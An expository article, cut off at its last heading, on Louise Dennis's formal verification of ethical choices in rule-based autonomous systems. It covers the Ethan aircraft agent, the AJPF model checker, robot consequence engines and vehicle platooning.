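# Louise Dennis's work on formally verifying the ethical choices of autonomous systems

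## What Dennis set out to prove, and how an agent's decisions are checked

Louise Dennis is a computer scientist at the University of Manchester. She works on formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to prove that a program meets its specification, and on machine ethics, which tries to build ethical reasoning into computer systems. Since 2013, she and various co-authors, especially Michael Fisher, have combined the two by writing programs that choose between actions on ethical grounds and then proving that the programs' choices follow their ethical rules.

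Dennis came to this work through logic. Her CV, *L. A. Dennis*, lists a degree in mathematics and philosophy from Oxford, a master's and a doctorate from Edinburgh, a lectureship at Nottingham, and a post at Liverpool from 2006 until she moved to Manchester in 2020. Her doctorate was in automated reasoning, which is getting computers to prove theorems, mainly in order to check software. She is now a Reader, according to her home page, though the CV still lists her as a Senior Lecturer. On the home page she also warns prospective doctoral students that her background is not in neural networks, deep learning or large language models. The programs she verifies make decisions by explicit rules that a person can read.

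### Trusting a pilot, certifying a program

A regulator has to certify an aircraft before it operates among the public, partly on evidence that it keeps to written rules. In Britain these include the Rules of the Air, which require, for example, that two aircraft approaching head-on each turn right. Fisher, Matt Webster and others had already used formal verification to check a program for flying an uncrewed aircraft against a few of these rules.

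Society expects more than obedience from a human pilot, though. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the 2013 paper that began this line of work, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues observed that everyone assumes a civilian pilot does not intend to commit murder with the aircraft and will break the Rules of the Air if necessary to save lives. No certifier tests either assumption, because human behaviour is too opaque to settle in advance. Once a program replaces the pilot, there is no basis for either assumption, but engineers can inspect the program and design it to meet requirements, including ethical ones. The paper's example is a requirement that an uncrewed aircraft "will never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option". In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) treat it as inevitable that an autonomous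 system will have to decide whether to obey a rule.

In November 2020, Pauli asked Dennis what happens if nobody verifies these systems (*AI3SD Interview with Dr Louise Dennis*, 2021). "In the worst case, people die," Dennis answered, and she cited a medical imaging system whose faulty software gave patients high doses of X-rays. The aerospace industry expects to need very high assurance for uncrewed aircraft, she said, while the car industry "is not even convinced it needs these kinds of techniques". In her view, how much risk a society accepts is partly a political decision.

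### Beliefs, goals and plans

When engineers analyse ordinary software, they ask what it does and when. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) also ask why software that makes its own decisions chose one action over another. A neural network can act autonomously, but its reasons are hard to extract, so the researchers put the important decisions in a "rational agent", a program with explicit reasons for its choices.

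The usual design for such a program is the BDI (beliefs, desires, intentions) agent. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, stored in memory as logical statements that can be false. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. These are technical terms and don't imply that the program has an inner life.

What the agent does with its beliefs and goals depends on plans, which a programmer normally writes in advance. Each has a trigger, a guard and a body. Here is one from the 2013 aircraft program:

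```
+das(intruder, headOn) : {B flightPhase(cruise)}
   <- -flightPhase(cruise), +flightPhase(eAvoid), +!avoid_collision;
```

The trigger, before the colon, is a new belief that the detect-and-avoid sensor (`das`) has picked up an intruder head-on. The guard, in braces, allows the plan only when the agent believes (`B`) that it is cruising. The steps in the body, after the arrow, are to drop the belief that it is cruising, add the belief that it is in emergency avoidance, and take on the goal (`+!`) of avoiding a collision, which will trigger other plans. The notation comes from Gwendolen, a BDI language that Dennis developed for verification. A Gwendolen agent repeatedly takes in perceptions and messages, picks an intention, finds a plan whose trigger and guard fit, and carries out the next step.

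Dennis's agents form the top layer of a hybrid architecture, in which the agent makes high-level decisions and conventional controllers carry them out. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the agent intervenes only if something changes or breaks. Certifiers already know how to assess autopilots through mathematical analysis, simulation and testing. The split also makes the agent small enough to check, because it rarely uses exact sensor values. For example, a controller alerts it when fuel falls below a threshold. The alert is either on or off, so the agent deals with a finite set of distinct situations, although the underlying physics is continuous.

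### Exploring every execution

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) compares the three main ways to check such a program. Testing is fast but samples only some of the possible executions. Theorem proving covers all of them but usually takes an expert and a lot of manual work. Dennis and her colleagues chose model checking, which also covers every execution and runs automatically, but needs a lot of time and memory.

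In their tutorial slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis explain the idea with a toy program that picks a whole number from 1 to 4 at random and then counts up or down to 2. The requirement is that the number eventually equals 2. A model checker negates this requirement, giving "the number never equals 2", and searches for an execution that fits the negation. The program has only four possible executions (2; 1, 2; 3, 2; and 4, 3, 2), and none of them fits, which proves that the program meets the requirement.

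AJPF, the model checker that Dennis and her colleagues built, works on the agent program itself. Many model checkers work instead on a simplified description of a program, which someone has to write first and may get wrong. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. Java programs run on a "virtual machine", and Java PathFinder has a modified one that records every choice made during a run and can back up to try the alternative. Dennis and her colleagues added a toolkit on top of this for building interpreters for BDI languages, including Gwendolen. The Autonomy and Verification group distributes the toolkit and AJPF together as the MCAPL framework.

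To check an agent, the analysts first find every perception its program can react to. Because the outside world cannot run inside a virtual machine, they replace it with a model that delivers or withholds each of those perceptions at random. AJPF runs the agent against this model and follows both branches of every random choice. During the run, a monitoring process tracks whether the execution so far fits the negated requirement. If it does, AJPF stops and returns that execution as a counterexample, which the programmer can use to find the fault. If AJPF explores every branch without finding a counterexample, the requirement holds for every combination of perceptions in the model.

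*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) gives a small example of an agent with two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows the path if it believes there is one. The requirement to be checked is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The agent may or may not perceive an obstacle, and may or may not perceive a path, so AJPF would try four combinations. The risky one is an obstacle on a visible path, because both rules apply and a carelessly written program might drive on. With *n* such on-or-off perceptions, there are 2ⁿ combinations every time the agent looks, which is one reason AJPF is slow. Fisher and Dennis say typical runs take minutes or hours, while checkers that work on simplified models take seconds.

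In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis and four co-authors checked an agent that controls a satellite. AJPF's exhaustive search found sequences of events that they had not provided for and that neither simulation nor testing had exposed. In one, a thruster broke again after a successful repair. In another, the agent learned of a broken thruster when it had already aborted. They wrote extra plans to cover these cases.

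### The right reasons

Requirements for AJPF are formulas in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with operators for time. The operator □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", that is, at some future moment. To these AJPF adds operators for the state of the agent, chiefly B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends". The head-on rule for aircraft becomes

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

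or, in words: it is always the case that if the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes that its own direction is to the right. A requirement on the satellite uses "eventually":

□(B ¬on_path → ◇ I on_path)

Whenever the satellite's agent believes it has left its path, it will at some point intend to return.

Both formulas are about what the agent believes and intends, and neither says where the aircraft or the satellite actually is. This is deliberate, and it is the central position in Dennis's work. In an unpredictable world, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, nobody can prove that an agent always does the right thing, but one can prove that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". Fisher, Dennis and Webster state the general requirement as a formula:

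B(φ → ◇ bad) → ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

They have two arguments for settling for this. The practical one is that no model of the real world is exact, so a proof about outcomes would only be a proof about the model. The other is an analogy with people. We count a person's conduct as safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see, and an agent can meet the same standard. This standard also separates accident from intent. If a robot causes harm because its beliefs were inaccurate, they call the agent "innocent", and it is the sensors or the model of the world that need fixing. If the agent believed the action was dangerous and took it anyway, the fault is in its decision-making, which is the part AJPF can check.

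The guarantee is correspondingly narrow. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a rescue robot that can be proved to leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. Its sensors may miss a survivor under rubble, and if the robot then leaves because it believes the area is empty, the proof still holds. If one assumes that the sensors reliably detect people and the motors work, one can also prove that the robot either finds the survivor or the area really is empty. But someone has to justify those assumptions by other means, and in later work Dennis and her colleagues check some of them while the system runs.

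"Even if you've done a verification, it still could be wrong," Dennis told Pauli, because every verification works on a simplification of the world. She said she had not yet resolved what verification adds beyond writing code responsibly. She hoped to make it part of the programmer's ordinary process, so that verifiers would not "seem like hostile outsiders" who turn up to forbid things.

### Explicit ethics and human responsibility

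Verifying that an agent acts for ethical reasons requires those reasons to be in its program. Dennis relies here on a 2006 classification by the philosopher James Moor, which Dennis and Fisher (2024) set out in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. The lowest category covers systems that merely have an ethical impact, such as a fitness tracker that improves its user's health. Next are implicitly ethical systems, which behave well because their designers made them so, without considering right and wrong as they run. An explicitly ethical system considers right and wrong when it decides what to do. The highest category is the full moral agent, which can settle its own criteria for right and wrong.

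In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik argue that an implicitly ethical machine is preferable wherever one is feasible, because its builders can evaluate its moral choices before anyone uses it. They reserve explicit ethics for settings too complex or unpredictable for that. A car or a care robot may need it because it moves among people and can hurt them, while an industrial robot in a fenced-off area does not. In line with this, Ethan, Dennis's extension of Gwendolen for ethical choices, uses ethical reasoning only when the normal plans run out.

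In a top-down design, programmers write an ethical theory or a set of principles into the machine. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples of good and bad choices. Hybrids learn some of the inputs, such as how good or bad each outcome is, and apply a fixed theory to them. Dennis works top-down, mainly for the sake of verification. Explicit rules are symbolic programs, and computer scientists have decades of experience in proving things about those. Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that formal verification may currently be out of reach for purely learned systems, because any results are probabilistic and rest on strong assumptions, so these systems may have to be tested instead. Existing methods can still check learned ethics if the system learns a set of explicit rules.

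Her other reason is that people can read the rules and follow how the machine reached a decision. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) say that, without an explanation, people will put up with a satnav that picks an odd route but are unlikely to accept a system that violates someone's privacy. They argue that a machine that could seriously damage something a community holds as a moral value should be verified to the same standard as a safety-critical one.

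Dennis does not think any of this makes the machine a moral agent. The 2013 aircraft agent chooses its own actions, but people choose and rank its ethical principles. Because explicitly ethical systems are not full moral agents, Dennis and Fisher hold that the developer or deployer must ensure that the reasoning is ethical. Responsibility stays with the people who commission, design and build the machine, which Dennis sees as a reason for verification.

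Somebody also has to approve the ethics. Dennis told Pauli that a driver about to hit one of two people does not think long and hard, but a programmer can decide beforehand what the car will do, or at least how it will decide. She doubted that anyone wants a car to look up a pedestrian's criminal record first, but said many people do think children should take precedence over adults. A government, user group or householder needs some way to see what ethics a system contains and to "sign it off". She had no ready design for this, but did not think drivers would put up with filling in a 40-page form first.

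## How Ethan ranks plans and what was proved about it

Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster introduced Ethan in their 2013 conference paper and developed the theory further in the 2016 journal paper. They designed it for an uncrewed aircraft that gets into trouble its programmers did not anticipate. When the aircraft's ordinary plans run out, an Ethan agent gets new plans from elsewhere and uses a ranked list of ethical principles to choose between them.

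### Ethics as a fallback

Some earlier work in machine ethics relied on prohibiting unethical actions. According to the 2013 paper, M. Turilli argued that a person can break a rule and accept the punishment, but punishment means nothing to a machine, so its designers have to block wrong actions in advance. The roboticist Ronald Arkin took this approach with an "ethical governor" for military aircraft that blocks any plan it classifies as unethical.

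In Ethan, the ethical principles are "soft constraints", which the agent may violate if it has no more ethical option. Vetoing unethical plans is little help when an aircraft is running out of fuel and has to land somewhere.

Dennis and her colleagues assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical, since formal verification has already shown that they follow the Rules of the Air. The agent consults its principles only when no plan applies or when it has tried one that does not seem to be working. As a result, it never considers alternatives to a rule-abiding plan that seems to work. A human pilot might break the Rules of the Air at once to save a life, but an Ethan agent could do so only after running out of plans that obey them.

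The erratic-intruder scenario shows how this works. (The researchers based their scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.) The aircraft is cruising when another approaches head-on. The agent's only plan is to turn right, as the Rules of the Air require, and wait briefly to see whether the danger passes. But the other pilot, who may be badly trained or malicious, does not take the expected evasive action, and the sensor keeps reporting an intruder.

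An ordinary Gwendolen agent would find that the same plan still applied and turn right again. An Ethan agent records which plans it has tried for its current goal and rules each one out after a single use. With no plans left, it sends an outside planner the goal and a list of the ethical principles that matter in the situation. The planner returns three plans, each labelled with the principles it risks violating:

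- Turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right.
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks the rule about staying above 500 feet and risks hitting both objects on the ground and another aircraft.
- Return to base, which risks hitting another aircraft.

The agent adds these to its plans, selects the most ethical one, turning left, and records it as tried. In the scenario, the intruder matches the turn. The agent then selects the return to base, and the intruder disappears from the sensor. This achieves the goal, and the aircraft goes back to cruising.

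Ruling out a plan after one use stops the agent from repeating a failure forever. But if the mildest option fails once, the agent cannot try it again for that goal, even if circumstances have changed, and has to choose a worse one.

The agent, rather than the planner, chooses the plan. The researchers could have sent the planner the full ranking of principles and let it return the single best plan, but this would have revealed the aircraft's ethical policy, which they thought could be undesirable. Keeping the choice inside the agent also helps with verification. Dennis and Fisher noted in 2018 that in an emergency a system may need planning or learning techniques that are hard to verify. Ethan lets a component that uses these techniques propose plans, and a program that AJPF can check chooses between them.

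### Ranking the principles

The 2013 paper starts from four abstract principles for civilian flight, which the researchers offer as examples. Ranked from most to least serious to violate, they are: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself (the aircraft), and do not damage property.

The designers translate abstract ethical principles into concrete ones for each context, because what an agent must avoid depends on its situation. Moving ten metres to the left, for example, may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. One concrete principle for line-up on the runway is "do not collide with airport hardware". In the prototype, each phase of flight is one context. Every concrete principle has a whole-number rank, and a higher number means a graver violation. The agent works only with the concrete principles.

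The journal paper's definitions, which Dennis and Fisher repeated in 2024, are more formal. An ethical principle, written *Eφ*, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a finite set of these principles with a total order, so that violating one principle is always graver than, less grave than, or as grave as violating another. Every policy also includes a dummy principle that is always satisfied and ranks below all the others, so any real violation is worse than none.

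The concrete ranks do not always follow the abstract order. In two of the three aircraft scenarios, damage to the aircraft itself has the lowest rank, below damage to other property, whereas the abstract list puts it above. This does not change which plan is chosen in either scenario, but it shows that translating the principles requires new ethical judgements, which someone has to get right for each context.

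Other researchers tend to describe Ethan only by the abstract list of four principles. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, say it deals with conflicts between air navigation regulations by relating them to the four principles and finding the smallest violation. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes it in almost the same words. These descriptions are slightly inaccurate, because an Ethan agent consults its policy when its plans fail, whether or not any regulations conflict, and the ranking itself includes the Rules of the Air alongside principles about collisions and damage.

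### Comparing plans

To compare two plans, the agent looks at the gravest violations first. Write *nᵣ(p)* for the number of principles of rank *r* that plan *p* risks violating. Then *p₁* is more ethical than *p₂* if

*nᵣ(p₁) < nᵣ(p₂)* at the highest rank *r* where the two numbers differ.

If the numbers are the same at every rank, the plans are equally ethical. (The definition printed in 2013 has a slip: its first condition compares the second plan's violations with each other, which no plan could satisfy. It makes sense only as a comparison between the two plans.)

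The low-fuel scenario uses most of this. The aircraft's fuel system raises an alert, the agent cannot find a safe landing site, and the planner offers three unsafe ones:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) |
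| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst of the three options because only it has a rank 5 violation. The other two each have one rank 4 violation. The power-line field also has one rank 3 violation, while the road has none at that rank, so the agent lands on the road.

The agent ranks the field with people as worse than the power-line field, even though the first risks violating only two principles and the second risks violating four. No number of lesser violations can outweigh a single more serious one, so the agent would accept any amount of damage to objects and infrastructure before risking a collision with a person. The ranks also don't show how much worse one violation is than another.

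In most cases the agent doesn't need a special rule for each exception. For example, it has no rule saying that it may land on a public road when it is low on fuel, because the permission follows from comparing the options. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) make this point about their own system, which compares actions in almost exactly the same way. They propose building such comparisons into the development of AI systems, including language models. Their system also has some strict rules that override all the ranked principles. It reports ties so that people can decide or add further principles, whereas Ethan's definition classes tied plans as equally ethical.

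In her slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis presents the ranking as an implementation of "prima facie duties", the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that hold unless a weightier one conflicts with them. The 2013 paper compares Ethan's principles with contrary-to-duty obligations, such as apologising for a broken promise, which come into force only when someone has neglected another duty. Ethan's principles, by contrast, are all in force at once, so the power-line field's lesser violations still count against it even though both the field and the road violate a principle of rank 4.

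The third scenario is a brake failure on the runway. If the aircraft continues straight on, it may hit a manned aircraft (rank 4). If it turns right, it may hit a member of staff (3) and damage itself (1). If it turns left, it may hit the runway lights (2) and damage itself (1). It turns left. The code printed for this scenario has the four ranks in reverse, which contradicts the paper's text and the code for the intruder scenario. With those numbers, the same comparison would send the aircraft straight on towards the manned one, and the agent would still be following its policy perfectly.

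### What AJPF checked

Most work in this field did not use formal proof. In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, more than half of the authors evaluated their systems informally or not at all, and the rest were split about evenly between those who used tests and those who used some kind of proof.

The requirements that AJPF checks can refer to an agent's beliefs, but they had no terms for ethics. So in 2013 Dennis and colleagues made Ethan store the relevant facts as beliefs, including which plans apply, which ones the agent has tried, and which principles each plan violates. When the agent selects a plan that violates a principle φ, it gains the belief *concern(φ)*. A new rule lets the agent deduce *others_violate(L)*, which is true when every untried plan violates at least one principle in the list *L*.

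They then checked the erratic-intruder scenario. In their model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any of the three plans might succeed or fail, and AJPF explored every order in which the agent might try them. The principles were φ₁ (turn right), φ₂ (stay above 500 feet), φ₃ (do not hit objects on the ground) and φ₄ (do not hit aircraft), with ranks 2, 2, 3 and 4. There were four requirements:

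```
□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
□(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))
□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))
```

The last requirement means that if the agent selects a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, every plan it has not yet tried carries the same risk. All four requirements held. For each one, AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

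Dennis and her colleagues summarise the result as showing that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every other available plan violates one at least as grave. This is weaker than showing that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. Suppose the agent has already tried turning left, and only the emergency landing and the return to base remain. The landing violates φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, with ranks 2, 3 and 4, and the return to base violates only φ₄. An agent that chose the landing would satisfy all four requirements, because the return to base violates φ₄, which is in every list. But the plan order rules out this choice, because the two plans are equal at rank 4 and the landing is worse at rank 3.

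This gap in the requirements does not mean the program is faulty. In the scenario, the agent does return to base. The researchers say that "further similar properties" can establish that it always chooses the most ethical option. For instance, one could require that the agent never selects the emergency landing before trying to return to base. The researchers are also unhappy with storing beliefs only for verification, since extra beliefs could in principle affect what the program does. Extending AJPF's logic to avoid this was outside the scope of the 2013 paper.

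In the slides, Dennis lists three ways in which the team varied the aircraft example. One is the 2013 approach, with fixed plans that may succeed or fail. In a later variation, the plans were anonymous, and AJPF went through every combination of principles that they might violate to check that the aircraft always made the least unethical choice. This tests the selection mechanism more generally, because it does not depend on the plans that a particular planner returns.

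The remaining approach fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher described this check for the emergency landing, adding an empty field to the three sites, which gave 16 combinations of available and unavailable sites. They confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if there is no empty field. The check partly tests the ranking, since a badly chosen one could produce landings that its designers did not want. Dennis and Fisher's account labels each site with the four abstract principles. Under those labels, the road and the power-line field tie because both risk only property damage. The more detailed principles of 2013 separate them.

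According to the 2016 abstract, the overall result is that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". Besides this qualification about beliefs, Drechsler and Plump add another important one, that the result holds according to a specified policy. AJPF cannot determine whether that policy is a good one.

### What the proofs take for granted

In 2013 the researchers had no real planner and instead wrote "pseudo-planners" that returned fixed plans for each scenario, with the labels already attached. The agent uses those labels without checking them, so a planner that wrongly reports an empty road can mislead it just as a faulty sensor can. Dennis and Fisher acknowledged in 2018 that case studies in machine ethics, including their own, either collect evidence in very simple ways or assume that an "oracle" supplies it. Predicting which principles a manoeuvre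 will violate may well be harder than comparing the plans afterwards.

The labels also record only whether a plan risks violating a principle, not how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. The agent can't distinguish a small chance of injuring one person from near-certain death for twenty if both fall under "do not collide with people". And because a single graver violation outweighs everything below it, a remote risk to a person counts for more than the certain destruction of a power line. Someone has to decide how probable a harm must be before the planner attaches the label, and Ethan's policy provides no way to set that threshold.

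The ranking also depends on how the designers divide up the principles, because the agent counts violations at each rank. Splitting one principle into two of the same rank can make a plan look worse without any change in the harm it would do. Dennis and Fisher pointed out that Ethan treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft separately, although both are about safety. They said that researchers did not understand what makes a suitable basic principle, or how far principles need information about severity and uncertainty.

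The agent also has to be in exactly one context at a time, and the designers have to know all the contexts in advance. If two contexts overlap, the agent may be unable to rank some plans. Suppose φ₂ is graver than φ₁ in one context, and φ₃ is graver than φ₁ in the other. Neither context ranks φ₂ against φ₃, so the agent cannot choose between a plan that violates φ₂ and a plan that violates φ₃. For unfamiliar contexts, the 2013 paper suggests a second software agent that represents the context and tells the aircraft what its abstract principles mean there. The researchers left both problems to future work.

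Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, criticises the method for assuming a single, foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The criticism about context is largely fair, although Ethan can switch between contexts if its designers have foreseen them all. The criticism about plans is mistaken, because Ethan is designed to choose between several.

Dennis and her colleagues called the 2013 verification preliminary and left open how well it would scale. Fifty-four states is very few for a model checker, and the more general checks grow quickly as plans and principles are added. There are 4,096 ways to label three anonymous plans with four principles, and more than a million with four plans and five principles.

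## Carrying the method over to robots and road vehicles

Ethan's planner supplied plans with their ethical risks already labelled. A robot has to work out those risks from sensor readings while the things around it move. Dennis and Fisher worked on this problem with the roboticist Alan Winfield, whose robots simulate each possible action before choosing one. The simulation replaces Ethan's labels, and AJPF checks the program that compares the predicted outcomes.

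### The consequence engine

Winfield and two colleagues built the first version in 2014 and called it a "consequence engine". In their scenario, a person is walking towards a hole. A robot should normally avoid bumping into people, but a collision would do less harm than the fall. The engine scores each simulated outcome for the person and for the robot, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it picks from its usual safe actions. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person.

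The group tested the idea on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots, with other e-pucks standing in for humans. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the robot always diverted a single "human" from the hole. When there were two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The failures reflect bad luck as well as bad choices, because the robot sometimes didn't have time to reach both "humans".

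To check whether the choices themselves were right, the three researchers rewrote the engine within the MCAPL framework. The new version goes through a list of those at risk, with humans ahead of the robot. It adds up the humans' scores for each action, keeps the actions with the lowest total, and then keeps the ones among these that are best for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

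AJPF needs a finite number of situations, so a 5×5 grid with a hole in the middle replaced the physical arena. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. It did prove a narrower property, that a human never falls in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

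Even this was partly an accident of the set-up. The robot should sometimes have had to choose between two humans, but whenever both were in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second. Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, the first human never fell, and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The e-puck robots had produced very different figures, mainly because the model's grid was so crude.

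The more useful check left out the grid. AJPF gave the engine four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes (a human or the robot in the hole, a human or the robot in a collision), which makes 65,536 cases. It proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It also proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if it predicts that every other action will either do the same or harm a human. As with Ethan, these results hold even if the predictions are wrong.

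The engine looked only one action ahead, so it could move the robot into a position where every next action was bad. It also could not rank a disaster for the robot above a trivial harm to a human, so it would let the robot be destroyed rather than come too close to someone.

### A robot that intervenes

A governor that only vetoes actions cannot rescue anyone unless some other component proposes a rescue. The 2014 robot got around this by considering every square of a grid as a possible destination, which is impractical in most settings. In 2019, Bremner and colleagues added a planner that proposes interventions. Their "ethical layer" sits between the part of the controller that suggests tasks and the part that turns a task into movements. It works as follows:

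1. A simulator predicts where each suggested task will take the robot and the human, and how close each will come to danger.
2. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, the planner adds three more, which are points on the human's predicted path where the robot could get in the way. One is the earliest point it can reach in time, and the others are further along. The simulator tests these too.
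3. A BDI decision module compares all the tasks and selects the most ethical.
4. An "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, logs the positions, predictions, beliefs, rules and comparisons behind each decision, so that people can examine them later.

The researchers used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test ethical code because the laws are simple and well known, but they don't recommend them as a real code. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

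The decision module applies the laws as a series of tie-breaks. It picks the task that keeps the human further from danger. If tasks tie, it picks the one that gets the robot closer to where a human told it to go, and if they still tie, the one that keeps the robot safer. Two tasks tie on a measure if both are good enough, for instance if both keep the human beyond a set distance from the danger. Choosing these thresholds is therefore partly an ethical decision. An earlier design combined all the measures into one score, which was harder to explain and to verify.

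The researchers tried the system on two NAO humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One played the human and walked at about 2 centimetres per second, half the speed of the ethical robot. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

| Test | "Human" | Robot's goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, its own goal | Went to B instead |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, on the human's orders | Went to A |
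| Rescue | Walks towards A | B, its own goal | Intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Rescue before orders | Walks towards A | A, on the human's orders | Intercepted the human, then went to A |
| Rescue with an extra rule | Walks towards A | B, its own goal | Intercepted the human closer to A, then went to B |

In the first rescue, the robot compared five tasks: going to A, going to B, and going to each of three interception points. Only the first two interception points kept the human safe, and the robot chose the one further from danger. The simulator's estimates of the walking times were wrong, so the robot approached from the side instead of meeting the human on the path. The rescue still worked because the ethical layer re-evaluated the choice about once a second. The extra rule made the robot prefer points where it would have longer to wait, which made the interception more accurate.

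These tests were demonstrations, and Bremner and colleagues describe one trial of each, which they say is representative of several. The "human" also behaved exactly as modelled in the simulator. It walked straight towards an object, did not know that A was dangerous, and stopped when the robot came within half a metre. A real person might walk around the robot instead.

The proof covers only the decision module. With two tasks available, AJPF tried every combination of results on the three measures (first task better, second task better, or a tie) and confirmed one property for each law:

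- If the agent selects task 1, task 2 would not have kept the human safer.
- If it selects task 1 although task 2 would bring it closer to its commanded destination, then task 2 puts the human in more danger.
- If it selects task 1 although task 2 is safer for the robot, then task 2 either puts the human in more danger or takes the robot further from its commanded destination.

The paper's formulas for the first and third laws have some terms swapped, so this list follows its explanations instead. Each check covered 1,192 states and took 43 to 52 seconds.

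With three tasks, the researchers gave up on the first attempt after a week. The model also chose the results of comparisons at random, which allowed circles in which task 1 beat task 2, task 2 beat task 3, and task 3 beat task 1. The module then found no best task and selected nothing, so AJPF could not prove that the robot always ends up with a task. Once the researchers ruled out such circles, this property and the three laws all held. Verifying each law took between 64 and 76 hours and 1,708,076 states. The researchers also argued informally that real distances and times cannot produce such circles.

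Dennis and her colleagues consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three, but in the rescue tests the robot chose between five. The result probably holds for five as well, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but AJPF did not check this. AJPF also checked an automatic translation of the robot's Python code, not the code itself, so the result applies to the robot only if the translation is correct.

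No proof covers the simulator. If it wrongly predicts that the human is heading for B, the module can apply Asimov's laws correctly and still let the human walk into danger.

### Timing and traffic rules

A car has much less time to revise a decision than a robot moving at 4 centimetres per second. AJPF's logic does not measure time, so "eventually" could mean a millisecond or an hour. For road vehicles, Dennis and her co-authors therefore combined AJPF with UPPAAL, which checks timed automata (models made of states, transitions between them, and clocks).

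Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to platoons, convoys of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control. An agent in each vehicle makes the decisions. AJPF checks the agent's program but is too slow for a whole platoon. UPPAAL checks the platoon's timing on a model that simplifies the agents' reasoning. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) treats the vehicles' positions as a third, separate problem. Dividing the verification this way makes it feasible, but the models have to describe the same vehicles. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, say that how to keep such models consistent is an open question.

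In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) applied the same pair of tools to three road junction rules from the UK Highway Code. They wanted a "Digital Highway Code" that a vehicle could follow and that changed the existing code as little as possible. They first modelled the system as timed automata and then programmed an agent to follow the rules. They checked 18 properties of the design in UPPAAL and 12 properties of the agent in AJPF.

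That study was about obeying the rules. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher propose a second agent for cases where a driver ought to break one. This ethical agent watches the road and sends recommendations to the agent that drives. It gives 10 points for the safety of other road users, 10 for the safety of the passengers and 9 for obeying the traffic rules, and takes off a point or two for minor damage. In their example, the light is green but a pedestrian is hurrying across. Protecting the pedestrian scores 10 and obeying the light scores 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking. (It is doubtful that this breaks a rule in Britain, where a green light means go only if the way is clear.)

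If there is also a car close behind, the two options score 10 each, and the ethical agent asks the human driver to take over, which would be hard to do in the second or two before a collision. The driving agent may also reject any recommendation, so a proof about the ethical agent alone would not show that the car behaves ethically. The system was still only a design, and the three planned to program it in Gwendolen and check it with AJPF.

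### When the assumptions fail

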